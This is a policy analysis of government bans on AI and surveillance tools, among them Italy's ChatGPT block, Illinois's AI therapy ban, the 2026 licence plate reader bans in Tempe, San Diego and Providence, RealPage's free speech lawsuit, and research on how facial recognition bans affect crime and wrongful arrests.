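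Users could also switch to another tool, though the two teams disagree about which were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues say these launched in Europe later, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. The launch dates support Bonabi and colleagues. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid program that completes code and also used OpenAI's technology, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in languages it did not fully support. They treat the two falls as similar, and the difference could be due to chance, but a smaller fall in the fully supported languages is what one would expect if some programmers had switched to Copilot.

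### New York City's schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released it. The department worried about pupils' learning and the safety and accuracy of the answers, and it argued that quick answers do not teach critical thinking. Schools that wanted to teach about AI could ask for access.

The block was not well suited to preventing what teachers feared most, which was pupils handing in essays they had not written. Pupils write most essays at home, where the department controls neither the internet connection nor the device. At school, a pupil could also disconnect from the wi-fi and use a phone's mobile connection. The people most restricted were teachers who wanted to show the tool to a class and pupils whose only computer was the school's.

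In May 2023 the schools chancellor, David Banks, withdrew the block. He wrote in the education news site Chalkbeat that the first reaction had been fearful and had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. The department promised teachers examples and other resources.

Nobody has properly measured how much New York's pupils used ChatGPT at home during the block, or whether the block changed their homework. A study would need data on pupils' own devices, or a reliable way of telling which essays ChatGPT had written. The economists studying Italy could use GitHub's public records instead, but schoolwork has no equivalent. Banks withdrew the block because he thought it hindered teaching, so his decision is poor evidence on whether it reduced cheating.

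### Chatbot therapy in Illinois

Illinois bans the use of AI to provide therapy but does not ban general chatbots. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 4 August 2025. Its stated aim is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI only for limited tasks. According to Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), these are administrative work and "supplementary support", neither of which includes therapeutic conversation with a client.

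A therapist in Chicago may therefore use software to schedule appointments but may not let a chatbot counsel a patient between sessions, even if the patient agrees and the therapist reads every message.

Nevada passed a similar ban shortly before Illinois. Orrick, a law firm, also compares the Illinois law with recent efforts in Utah and Colorado, but Utah's 2025 law is much milder because it lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they meet conditions such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

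The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates complaints and can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Particle's *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone. Relying on complaints is less of a weakness in Illinois than under New York City's hiring law, because companies have to advertise therapy chatbots to find customers, and officials can find the ads. Satisfied users are unlikely to complain, but competitors and therapists' associations have a reason to.

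The company behind Ash, a chatbot built for therapy, blocked users in Illinois before any penalty, while it waited to learn what the law required. A company could instead keep its chatbot available but advertise it as a wellness coach rather than a therapist, because the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It is uncertain whether this would work, since the law defines therapy broadly enough to include services meant to improve someone's mental health. An investigator would have to look at what the chatbot does in conversation as well as what the company calls it.

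General chatbots are a bigger gap. Someone in Illinois who can no longer open Ash can still talk about a divorce and sleepless nights with ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as therapy. Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions* cites an April 2025 Harvard Business Review study that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The ranking drew on posts in online forums, so it does not reliably show how many people use chatbots this way, but it does suggest that many were already confiding in general chatbots before Illinois acted.

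There is no evidence on whether Ash's former users switched to those chatbots. Researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring Indiana before and after August 2025, as the economists compared Italy with France, but they would need the companies' private records of conversations. The law did what its sponsors wanted if most users saw a therapist instead of talking to software. If they moved to a general chatbot, they may have swapped a product designed for people in distress for one designed to answer any question, and it is not clear which is safer.

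### Blocking a tool with many uses

Italy's order was more effective at pressuring OpenAI than at keeping users out. OpenAI agreed to changes within weeks because it had a large market to protect and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A developer with no staff or revenue in Europe would have had less reason to cooperate. The Garante also could not have used this method against a model that people had already downloaded to their own computers, because no company could have switched it off.

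The Garante was worried about privacy and children, but its order also took the tool away from programmers and financial analysts. Such disruption can put a government under pressure to end a block early, and both Italy and New York City restored access within months. San Francisco's police ban has lasted since 2019 partly because few people other than the police wanted to use the software, and the police could still investigate crimes without it.

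By banning only therapy, Illinois avoided most of these drawbacks, and its residents can still use ChatGPT for work or homework. But they can also have much the same conversation with a product that nobody advertises as a therapist. To change that conversation, legislators would have to regulate how companies run general chatbots, for example by requiring the chatbots to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis line. Such a rule would reach people whom a ban on therapy apps does not.

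## Repeal, veto, court challenge and preemption

Most facial recognition bans have outlasted the blocks on ChatGPT, but New Orleans and Virginia reversed theirs within two years. In 2026, mayors opposed new bans on licence plate cameras, and a federal judge stopped New York State from enforcing part of its law on rent-setting software.

### New Orleans, Virginia and Vermont

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020, after the police department admitted hiding its use of facial recognition from the city council for years. EPIC (2022), a privacy campaign group, notes that the ordinance also banned most licence plate readers and devices that imitate phone masts to track mobile phones.

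Murder then became the main issue in the city's politics. New Orleans had about 120 murders in 2019, about 200 in 2020 and nearly 220 in 2021, and the number was still rising in 2022. Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to lift the ban, and the police argued that a shrinking force needed the technology. In May 2022 EPIC and other groups wrote to the council urging it to keep the ban. They argued that the banned tools had no demonstrated effect on crime, and warned of racial bias and data breaches. The council voted 4 to 2 that July to repeal the ban.

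The murder figures are weak evidence against the ban. Most of the increase came in 2020, before the council passed it, and murders rose across the United States that year. But the murders were in the news every week, and supporters of the ban had no figures to show that it had prevented anything, because wrongful arrests that never happen aren't recorded.

The replacement rule, limited to violent crime cases, had some effect at first. Police made 15 requests in the first nine months, and the department refused one because it fell outside the policy, according to Biometric Update. Project NOLA's live alerts, which the council learned about much later, did not go through that process.

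Virginia's 2021 law barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later statute expressly authorised it, and legislators passed such a statute in 2022. Local police may now use the technology to identify people such as suspects, victims and witnesses, but not to track a known person through public places in real time. They also may not cite a match in an affidavit as grounds for a warrant.

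Virginia also requires the software to have a true positive rate of at least 98% in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. This rate measures only how often the software finds a person whose photograph is in the database. If the database has no photograph of the suspect, the software may still return a list of strangers who look similar. The 98% figure does not show how often the software makes these false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

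Vermont banned police from using facial recognition in 2020 and kept the ban a year later, when the legislature added an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. An officer who has a picture of a victim or suspect may use the software to look for that person in photographs and videos that police have lawfully seized in the investigation. This can save investigators from looking through thousands of files by hand, but they may not use the exception to search driving licence records or any other database of the general public.

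Child exploitation was probably the hardest objection for supporters of the ban to answer, and the exception addressed it without giving police general access. San Francisco's amendment for phones with built-in facial recognition was similarly narrow. Both bans are still in force. In New Orleans, by contrast, the demand concerned violent crime in general, and no narrow exception would have met it.

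### The pause in new bans and the revival

Facial recognition bans stopped spreading in 2022 and 2023. Rising crime is one likely reason, since the arguments that persuaded New Orleans to repeal its ban would also have discouraged other councils from passing one. Another is that the most willing cities, such as San Francisco, Oakland and Boston, had already passed bans. When interest returned, some legislators proposed narrower limits. Biometric Update reported that Ann Arbor, Michigan, was due to vote on a measure to stop prosecutors from using a match as the sole or primary evidence. The measure would still have let police run searches.

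Outright bans returned in 2026, mostly on automated licence plate readers, whose stored records let police see where a car has been. Many cities rent theirs from Flock Safety. Some of the old objections still applied, but councillors now also worried that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could search the records, even in cities that had promised not to help with deportations.

These bans were also harder to pass than most early facial recognition bans. Portland's police had no facial recognition to give up in 2020, but police in Tempe, San Diego and Providence had cameras on the streets and could cite cases in which they had used them.

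### Tempe

Tempe, Arizona, switched off its Flock cameras in August 2026, before its council considered a ban. Buchanan (2026), in *Tempe weighs first-of-its-kind municipal ALPR camera ban*, reports that other cities in the area had cancelled Flock contracts in recent months and that the system had been misused at other local police forces. Tempe's police chief, Kenneth McCoy, opposed the ban, saying the department had strengthened its rules and had found no misuse before the cameras went off. Bobby Nichols, the council member behind the ban, asked how many cases police had solved before and after they got the cameras, but McCoy did not have the figures.

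Tempe's council passed the ordinance by 6 votes to 1 on 15 October. City agencies may not obtain or use license plate readers, or query anyone else's system or data, according to The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026). Without the ban on queries, a Tempe detective could ask a colleague in the next town to run a search, as San Francisco and Austin officers did with facial recognition.

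Nichols had to add exceptions to win enough votes. According to The State Press, they cover data that other cities supply without a request, joint police investigations, search warrants and subpoenas. Council member Doreen Garlid said the changes decided her vote, because the first draft would have made it harder to solve crimes that crossed city boundaries. A policy strategist from the ACLU of Arizona told the council that the exceptions were too vague, particularly on subpoenas, but still urged it to pass the ordinance. The chair of the county Libertarian Party, who wanted police to publish every use of the exceptions, said council members had "butchered" the original.

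Joint investigations may be the widest gap. Car thieves and drug dealers often cross city boundaries, so a detective who wants plate data may have a plausible reason to call a case joint. Without the public reports that the Libertarians asked for, the council would struggle to learn how often this happens. The ordinance also binds only city agencies. The State Press photographed a Flock camera on Arizona State University's Tempe campus in August, and a city council has no authority over a state university.

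The ACLU of Arizona thought the proposal was the first of its kind by a US city. New Orleans had already banned most plate readers in a broader 2020 ordinance, but that ordinance did not last.

### San Diego

San Diego's council instead used the city's surveillance ordinance, which lets it review its authorisation of each surveillance technology every year. Members had voted several times to keep the plate readers, including by 5 votes to 3 in December 2025, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a page that compiles news reports.

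Support weakened in October 2026, when councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras several times, said that families feared ICE was using them. The Dispute Index reports nearly 13,000 searches by outside agencies, including some by ICE and Border Patrol, before the police noticed and ended the access. The department said it did not share the data with other agencies.

On 12 November the news site Voice of San Diego reported that the department's internal affairs investigators had used the system to look into an officer suspected of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025 they had the plate records searched for the officer's car and the woman's, but the search did not place the cars near each other. The department said its policy allowed such searches and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations.

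The department's defence did not help the cameras' supporters. The mayor, Todd Gloria, had called the city's safeguards some of the strongest in the nation, but the police said they had broken no rule by searching for a crime victim's car. Raul Campillo, a councilman who had backed the programme, withdrew his support the same day. Even the officers' union objected to using the cameras in non-criminal investigations.

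On 16 November the council voted unanimously to end the city's use of plate readers, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the local broadcaster KPBS that the refugee advocacy group PANA republished. The mayor had said in October that limiting the cameras would make life easier for criminals. Four days before the vote, Campillo's change of mind gave opponents an expected six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto, and the mayor then promised not to veto the decision. In a second vote the council also ended the Smart Streetlights programme, according to Aceves's *San Diego City Council votes to cancel use of license plate readers* (2026).

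San Diego's vote withdrew permission for plate readers but did not forbid them, so a future council could authorise them again by an ordinary vote. The city has reversed its surveillance policy before. PANA's copy of a newspaper history, *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), reports that the city agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras and that public opposition ended the project. The council approved plate readers in 2023, and they went up on smart streetlights the next year.

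### Providence, New Bedford and the mayors

The city council in Providence, Rhode Island, passed a ban on plate readers on its second and final vote on 3 December 2026. Ahlquist (2026), in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*, quotes a broad definition that includes any camera, software or database that captures, searches or shares plate or vehicle-location data for law enforcement. The definition exempts toll collection, parking access and traffic enforcement that state law authorises. Police officials told the council that the cameras had helped reduce crime and suggested finding another supplier if the problem was Flock.

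Council president Rachel Miller's case was largely about Flock. Miller cited research by US senator Ron Wyden on a 2025 trial in which Flock gave federal agencies access to its system. Customs and Border Protection ran about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations about 175. Flock admitted wrongly telling customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and blamed poor internal communication. Another supplier might be more honest, but the city would still depend on that company's account of who had searched its data.

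The ban would leave most of the cameras in Providence running, because the city has no power over State Police cameras. The State Police have an estimated 100 there, while a student report from Rhode Island College counted 68 city cameras. The ban's broad definition might stop city officers from searching the state's records, but it is less clear that it would stop them from acting on a tip from the State Police.

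Mayor Brett Smiley promised to veto the ordinance. It had passed by 9 votes to 3, and the council needs ten votes to override a veto, according to News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026). Supporters on the 15-seat council would need one more vote, from either the three members who voted no or the three who did not vote. As of 5 December, the mayor had not yet vetoed the ordinance.

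Jon Mitchell, the mayor of New Bedford, Massachusetts, vetoed the council's temporary ban on license plate cameras and proposed rules for them instead, which he said could be "the national model". A lawyer for the ACLU disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). The council overrode the veto by 8 votes to 3 in November, according to The Providence Focal's *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). The cameras had been off since August and the contract had expired, so Mitchell was trying to restart the system.

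| City | Council vote in 2026 | What the measure does | Mayor | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 6–1 in October | Bans city agencies from obtaining, using or querying plate readers, with exceptions | Corey Woods, who has a vote on the council, welcomed the added exceptions | Passed; cameras off since August |
| San Diego | Unanimous, in November | Withdraws permission for plate readers and Smart Streetlights | Promised not to veto | Programme ended |
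| New Bedford | 8–3 to override, in November | Temporary ban on the city's use | Vetoed | Ban stands |
| Providence | 9–3 in December | Bans plate readers, except for tolls, parking and some traffic enforcement | Promised a veto | Veto expected |
| Scottsdale | Approved in December | Restricts police use | No veto reported | Passed |

Tempe banned police licence plate reader cameras. Neighbouring Scottsdale kept its cameras but restricted how police use them, as Ryman (2026) reported on 2 December in *Scottsdale adds new rules for police license plate reader cameras*.

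A governor's veto can be harder to override than most mayors' vetoes because the legislature may have adjourned by the time the governor acts. In May 2025 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill that would have made Colorado the first state to ban rent-setting software that uses nonpublic competitor data. Polis argued that such software also has legitimate uses, such as identifying vacant homes, and that the state should not inadvertently ban them. The legislative session had ended three weeks earlier, so supporters could not override the veto and would have to pass a new bill in a later session. Colorado still had a possible remedy because it was already suing RealPage alongside the federal government and other states, but that case required proof of an antitrust violation.

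### RealPage's free speech argument

RealPage, the largest target of the rent laws, made its first court challenge in April 2025, when it sued Berkeley before the city's ban on rent-setting software took effect. It argued that the ordinance violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Berkeley delayed the ordinance, and RealPage dropped the suit in January 2026, so no judge decided whether the ban was lawful. RealPage still gained several months without the ban, and other small cities could see that passing a similar one might mean paying to defend a federal lawsuit.

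New York State had more resources to defend itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 16 October 2025, according to Multifamily Dive, and RealPage sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, in November, weeks before the law took effect. Newsday reported that the company wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. To get one, a challenger generally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that a court could not repair later.

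The two sides disagreed about what rent-setting software does. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and describes the company's business as advice about renting properties. If a program uses public listings from several owners to recommend that a landlord ask $2,100 for a flat, then in RealPage's view the recommendation is information, much like a consultant's opinion based on the same listings, and the landlord is free to ignore it.

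The attorney general replied that the law restricts conduct. As MLex (2026) summarises the state's argument, landlords who follow one program's prices form a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a shared intermediary without needing to speak to one another. On this view, the program's price recommendations are part of the illegal scheme. Courts have long accepted that free speech does not protect words used to carry out a crime or an illegal agreement such as price-fixing.

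The state's argument is strong if several landlords have agreed to follow the program, because its prices are then how they carry out the agreement. But New York's law requires no proof of an agreement, so it also covers a landlord who has no agreement with anyone and finds the program's estimate useful. RealPage's comparison with a consultant is more convincing for that landlord.

On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni, of the federal court in Manhattan, granted the injunction. Devlin, a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, explains the ruling in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. Caproni decided that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection than political speech, and courts test laws that restrict it with "intermediate scrutiny". The government must show that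 the law directly serves a substantial interest and is a reasonable fit for it. Caproni found that the provision against setting rents based on such recommendations would probably fail this test.

The judge called the ruling a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. The ruling is not a final judgment, and it blocks only part of the law. It restrains only the attorney general, so it is unclear how far it would protect a landlord from a lawsuit by someone else. In October the state asked the judge to reconsider and cancel the order, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage urged her to keep it in place.

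### Other laws against software's advice

New York's law was easier to challenge than most of the local bans on rent-setting software because it also covers advice based on public listings. The state has to explain why landlords may read such listings but may not use a program that reads them. San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, largely do not restrict the use of public data, so they can argue that landlords coordinate by sharing private data and that their bans go no further than necessary.

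Broad wording keeps software companies from avoiding a ban by switching to public data, but it also gives them a better argument in court. Even San Francisco's ordinance restricts recommendations, so landlords facing tenant lawsuits under the local bans will probably raise the free speech defence too. The New York ruling does not bind judges in California, Pennsylvania or Washington State, but they are likely to read it.

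Devlin thinks the ruling could also threaten laws on personalised pricing, especially those that restrict pricing recommendations, whether they regulate the companies that supply the advice or the businesses that follow it. One example is New York's One Fair Price Act. A city could answer that it regulates the price a shop charges, which is conduct, and leaves software free to recommend anything. But New York could make the same argument about rents, since the provision the judge blocked concerned landlords who act on a recommendation.

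Laws that require disclosure have done better. Another New York law requires businesses that set prices with personal data to tell customers: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued on free speech grounds, but the law survived, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. Courts are generally more lenient when a government requires a business to state a plain fact about its product than when it forbids the business to say something. New York City's hiring law, which requires employers to publish audits and notify candidates, looks safer than a ban on scoring applicants would be.

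Illinois's ban on chatbot therapy may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a therapy chatbot works entirely through words. The state could reply that it has always required a licence to practise as a therapist, and that an unlicensed human could not offer the same conversation. It is hard to predict which argument would win, and a company with few users in Illinois has little reason to risk fines to test the question in court.

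Bans on police use of facial recognition are much safer from this kind of challenge. A city that tells its own officers not to use a tool is managing its staff, and neither the officers nor the software's seller has a constitutional right to make the city use it. This is probably one reason San Francisco's ban has lasted longer than any other. The police can still lobby against it, and voters can elect supervisors who would repeal it.

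### State and federal preemption

A state can also override a city's ban. A 2023 Texas law stops cities from regulating in fields such as property, labour and business that the state's own codes already cover, unless the state has expressly allowed it. That law is an obstacle for any Texas city that wants to ban rent-setting software, but Austin can still tell its own police not to use facial recognition.

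In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. The ban on enforcement covered "automated decision systems", defined to include software that uses data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. That definition fits hiring tools and rent-setting software, and probably facial recognition. The bill had exceptions, including one for laws that make AI easier to use, but none plainly protected the local bans.

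Senators from both parties objected, as did many governors and state attorneys general. The Senate first changed the clause so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn.

President Donald Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. The order could not cancel any state or city law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework that would override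 state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, and cities kept legislating. New York City's council voted for its surveillance pricing ban in November.

A future federal law might preempt some local bans and not others. The December 2025 order said that the legislation the White House wanted should not preempt state laws on child safety or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. If an exception for government use extended to cities, it would protect San Francisco's and Tempe's bans, because a police department's use of facial recognition is government use. It would not protect laws that bind private companies, such as the rent-setting bans, New York City's hiring law and Portland's rule for shops.

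## Effects on arrests and crime

Supporters of bans on police use of facial recognition wanted to prevent wrongful arrests and stop police from tracking people. Police warned that bans would leave more crimes unsolved. Two studies have tested this warning by comparing crime or arrests with and without bans, and their results conflict. No study measures the effect on wrongful arrests, so the evidence on those comes from lists of known cases.

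### Two studies of the bans

*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, compared changes in crime from 2017 to 2023 in eight Massachusetts cities and towns that banned facial recognition with changes in the rest of a sample of 293. Taliaferro tested property crime as a whole and 11 separate offences, and found a detectable change only in vandalism, which rose by about 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 people. This rise was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and 12 tests at that level would produce about one false positive by chance.

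Other versions of the analysis gave conflicting results. Taliaferro also used a method designed for laws that start at different times. With monthly data, it showed that the monthly robbery rate fell by 3.3 per 100,000 people after a ban. That equals the average rate for the whole sample, so the bans would have had to nearly eliminate robbery for the estimate to be right. With quarterly data there was no clear change. A third analysis compared the days just before and after bans in 14 cities nationwide, and robbery rose in the 30-day version. Taliaferro's two lists of ban dates also disagree, with Springfield's ban dated February 2020 in one and February 2021 in the other, which is a serious problem for a comparison that covers only a few weeks.

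Some of the eight places may have made little use of facial recognition before banning it. The ACLU obtained records of police requests to the state agency that holds driving licence photographs. The records show that officers in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had used the agency's facial recognition before their bans, but include no requests from Northampton, Easthampton, Springfield or Worcester.

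Kim and Joo (2025) found in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* that full bans were followed by a significant fall in clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by making an arrest. The fall did not differ between racial groups or between men and women. The lower clearance rates support the police warning. The lack of a racial difference counts against the idea that the software mainly adds arrests of Black people, because a ban would then have reduced those arrests most.

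But "significantly" means only that the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it could still be small. Many of the bans date from 2020, when the pandemic and the protests disrupted police work and clearance rates fell across the country. Some cities that passed bans, such as Minneapolis, also lost many officers soon afterwards. It is hard to separate the effect of a ban from the effects of whatever else was different about the cities that passed one that year.

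Searches also lead to few arrests compared with the number of crimes in a large city. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. That is about 37 arrests a year in a city of roughly 440,000 people.

### Too few cities to reveal a change in crime

A city of 200,000 people with the average robbery rate in Taliaferro's sample would have about 79 robberies a year. If its police used facial recognition as Miami's did, they would make about 17 arrests a year with it, perhaps four of them for robbery. If each of those four arrests would have prevented another robbery that year, a ban would raise robberies from 79 to 83, or by 5%.

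Robbery changes by more than that for other reasons. If a city's total typically differs from the trend in similar cities by 20% in a given year, averaging 24 cities reduces this noise to about 4% (20% divided by the square root of 24). A 5% rise would be barely larger than the noise. Researchers usually need an effect to be about 2.8 times the noise to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would take about 125 cities with bans for a 5% effect and more than 3,000 for a 1% effect.

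Taliaferro's main estimate of the bans' effect on robbery was close to zero, but its margin of error ran from a fall of 1.07 robberies a month per 100,000 people to a rise of 1.04, against an average of 3.3. The bans could have raised or cut robbery by almost a third without the analysis detecting it. Taliaferro concludes that police have no good evidence that the technology deters crime. That is fair, but the thesis doesn't show that the bans were harmless either.

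A single city's crime rate is even less informative. London's police credit live facial recognition with helping to reduce murders to 97 in 2025, the city's lowest murder rate on record, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But San Francisco, despite its ban, has a homicide rate about as low as in 1942, according to the policy journal Vital City. Crime has fallen in many American cities. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* reports 25% fewer homicides and 36% fewer robberies in 2025 than in 2019 in the cities it tracks.

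Licence plate readers may be easier to study, because they mainly help police with one kind of crime. Researchers writing in City Journal, a magazine published by a conservative think tank, found that car theft fell by about 11% in the year after police agencies installed them, compared with other agencies. Clearance of car thefts rose by about 16%. If those figures are right, the cities that banned plate readers in 2026 may see measurably more car theft and lower clearance than they would with the readers.

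### Cities that adopted the technology

Hundreds of police departments have adopted facial recognition, so studies of adoption can use much larger samples than studies of bans. But they provide only indirect evidence on bans, because a city that gives up the software may not return to how it was before adopting it.

*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 US cities in 2016. It used each city's characteristics to estimate how likely its police were to use facial recognition and what arrest rate to expect, then compared similar cities with and without the technology. This "doubly robust" method gives the right answer if either estimate is sound. Cities whose police used facial recognition had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, and the gap was widest among adults.

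In *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'*, a Politico investigation, Ng (2023) cites a study that found arrests of Black adults were 55% higher and arrests of white adults 21% lower in cities where police used facial recognition. Ng describes these differences as changes after police started using the technology, but the study compared different cities in a single year.

Software is unlikely to have caused differences this large. In a city that would otherwise arrest 2,000 Black adults a year, a 55% increase would mean 1,100 more arrests, while Miami's searches led to about 37 arrests a year. It is also unclear why searching for suspects would cut arrests of white people by a fifth. More likely, the departments that bought facial recognition already policed differently, in ways the data did not capture. For example, a chief who favours aggressive street policing may also like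 new technology.

Johnson and colleagues write in their abstract that police use "contributes to" the disparity. The lead researcher, Thaddeus Johnson, a former Memphis police officer, was more cautious with Ng and said there was not enough data to show causation. His suggested explanation is still plausible. Police search databases of past arrests, and if Black people are overrepresented in those databases, they will also be overrepresented in the lists of possible matches.

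Johnson and other colleagues published a second study in 2024, on violent crime. It followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and used differences in when their police adopted facial recognition, according to *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a summary by the German crime prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag. Felony violence and homicide fell in cities that adopted the technology, with larger reductions in those that adopted it earlier. Racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow. The summary does not give the size of any of these effects.

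Following the same cities over time is a stronger design, because permanent differences between cities no longer matter. But cities choose when to adopt facial recognition. A department may get it in the same year as more cameras and detectives, which could explain the fall in violence. A city may also buy it after an unusually violent year, when violence would probably have fallen anyway. Johnson and colleagues checked whether crime had followed similar trends in the cities before adoption, and the results supported their conclusions. This check helps detect adoption after an unusually violent year, but it does little to rule out the effects of cameras and detectives added at the same time.

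The larger reductions among early adopters are also puzzling, since the software of the 2000s was much less accurate than today's. The researchers think the benefits grow over time. Another possibility is that early adopters were better-funded departments that were improving in other ways.

The two studies' findings on race conflict less than they seem to, because the first study compared arrests in general and the second compared only arrests for violent offences, where police may have less discretion over whom they pursue.

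Later work has not confirmed the fall in violence. In a student thesis, Gao compared Chicago, whose police adopted the technology in 2013, with Milwaukee and with a forecast based on Chicago's own past crime. Gao found a link between adoption and vehicle theft but none with homicide, robbery or assault. However, a study of one city could easily miss a modest effect, so the thesis is only weak evidence against the larger study.

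### New Orleans after the repeal

When New Orleans replaced its ban in 2022, the council required police to report every facial recognition request, which Ng says no city had done before. In the first year, according to the reports Ng obtained, police made 19 requests, all for serious felonies, and the state police ran the searches.

| Result of request | Number |
|---|---|
| Police cancelled it after identifying the suspect another way | 2 |
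| Refused because the crime was not eligible | 2 |
| No match | 9 |
| Match to the wrong person | 3 |
| Other matches | 3 |

The only arrest came in September 2023, 11 months after the first search. Jeff Asher, a consultant to the council, said the technology might help in certain cases but was unlikely to change the crime trend. Eugene Green, the council member who introduced the repeal, said solving a single crime in ten years would be a victory if there were no abuse.

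Three of the six matches were wrong, but none is known to have led to a wrongful arrest. Officers seem to have checked the matches before arresting anyone. In one case, police learned who the real gunman was by monitoring jail phone calls. In another, they found that the matched person had not been in the area.

Only one of the 15 completed searches was for a white suspect. Council member JP Morrell called the department's use of the system "pretty obviously racist", while the department said race played no part in choosing which images to search. The reports cannot settle this because they do not include the race of suspects in similar crimes where officers had a usable photograph but did not request a search.

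The ban prevented one or two arrests if police would otherwise have used the technology at the same rate. This estimate leaves out the live alerts from Project NOLA, the private camera network. The figure of at least 34 arrests from those alerts comes from the network's social media posts, and the *Washington Post* struggled to verify it, according to the AI Incident Database. If the figure is right, the live alerts led to far more arrests than the searches the council had approved.

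### Known wrongful arrests

In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler counted 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match (*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*). By June the total was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The table lists the 14 by the police force that relied on the match, which was not always the force that made the arrest.

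| Year of arrest | Police force |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey; Detroit |
| 2020 | Detroit |
| 2021 | Three Maryland counties (one case); St. Louis |
| 2022 | Maryland transit police; Jefferson Parish, Louisiana |
| 2023 | Detroit; Reno, Nevada |
| 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida; Phoenix |
| 2025 | New York City; Fargo, North Dakota; Orlando, Florida |

Marketplace's *How facial-recognition technology can lead to wrongful arrests* (2023) reported five wrongful arrests as of April 2023, and the published total has risen quickly since. The arrests happened at a fairly even rate of one to three a year, but some took years to become public.

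None of these forces was under a ban at the time. This is weak evidence that bans work, because the places with lasting bans have about six million residents, or 2% of the US population. If the bans had no effect and wrongful arrests were spread evenly across the population, we would expect 0.3 of the 15 known cases in those places, and there would be about a 74% chance of finding none.

New York gives a better idea of how many wrongful arrests the bans may have prevented. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants there, has seen seven such arrests in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. At the same rate per resident, the places with bans would together have about one a year without them, and San Francisco alone would have about one every seven years. This estimate may be too high, because their police would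 probably search less often than New York's, or too low, because Legal Aid counts only the cases it knows about.

The ACLU's national list is also incomplete. It has only one arrest in New York, compared with Legal Aid's seven cases. It also did not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

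A wrongly arrested person can appear on a list only if they find out that police used the software, and many never do. Miami's police told fewer than 7% of the defendants in cases where they used it. Most departments don't have to disclose their use, according to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025). Someone who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence would probably not be counted either.

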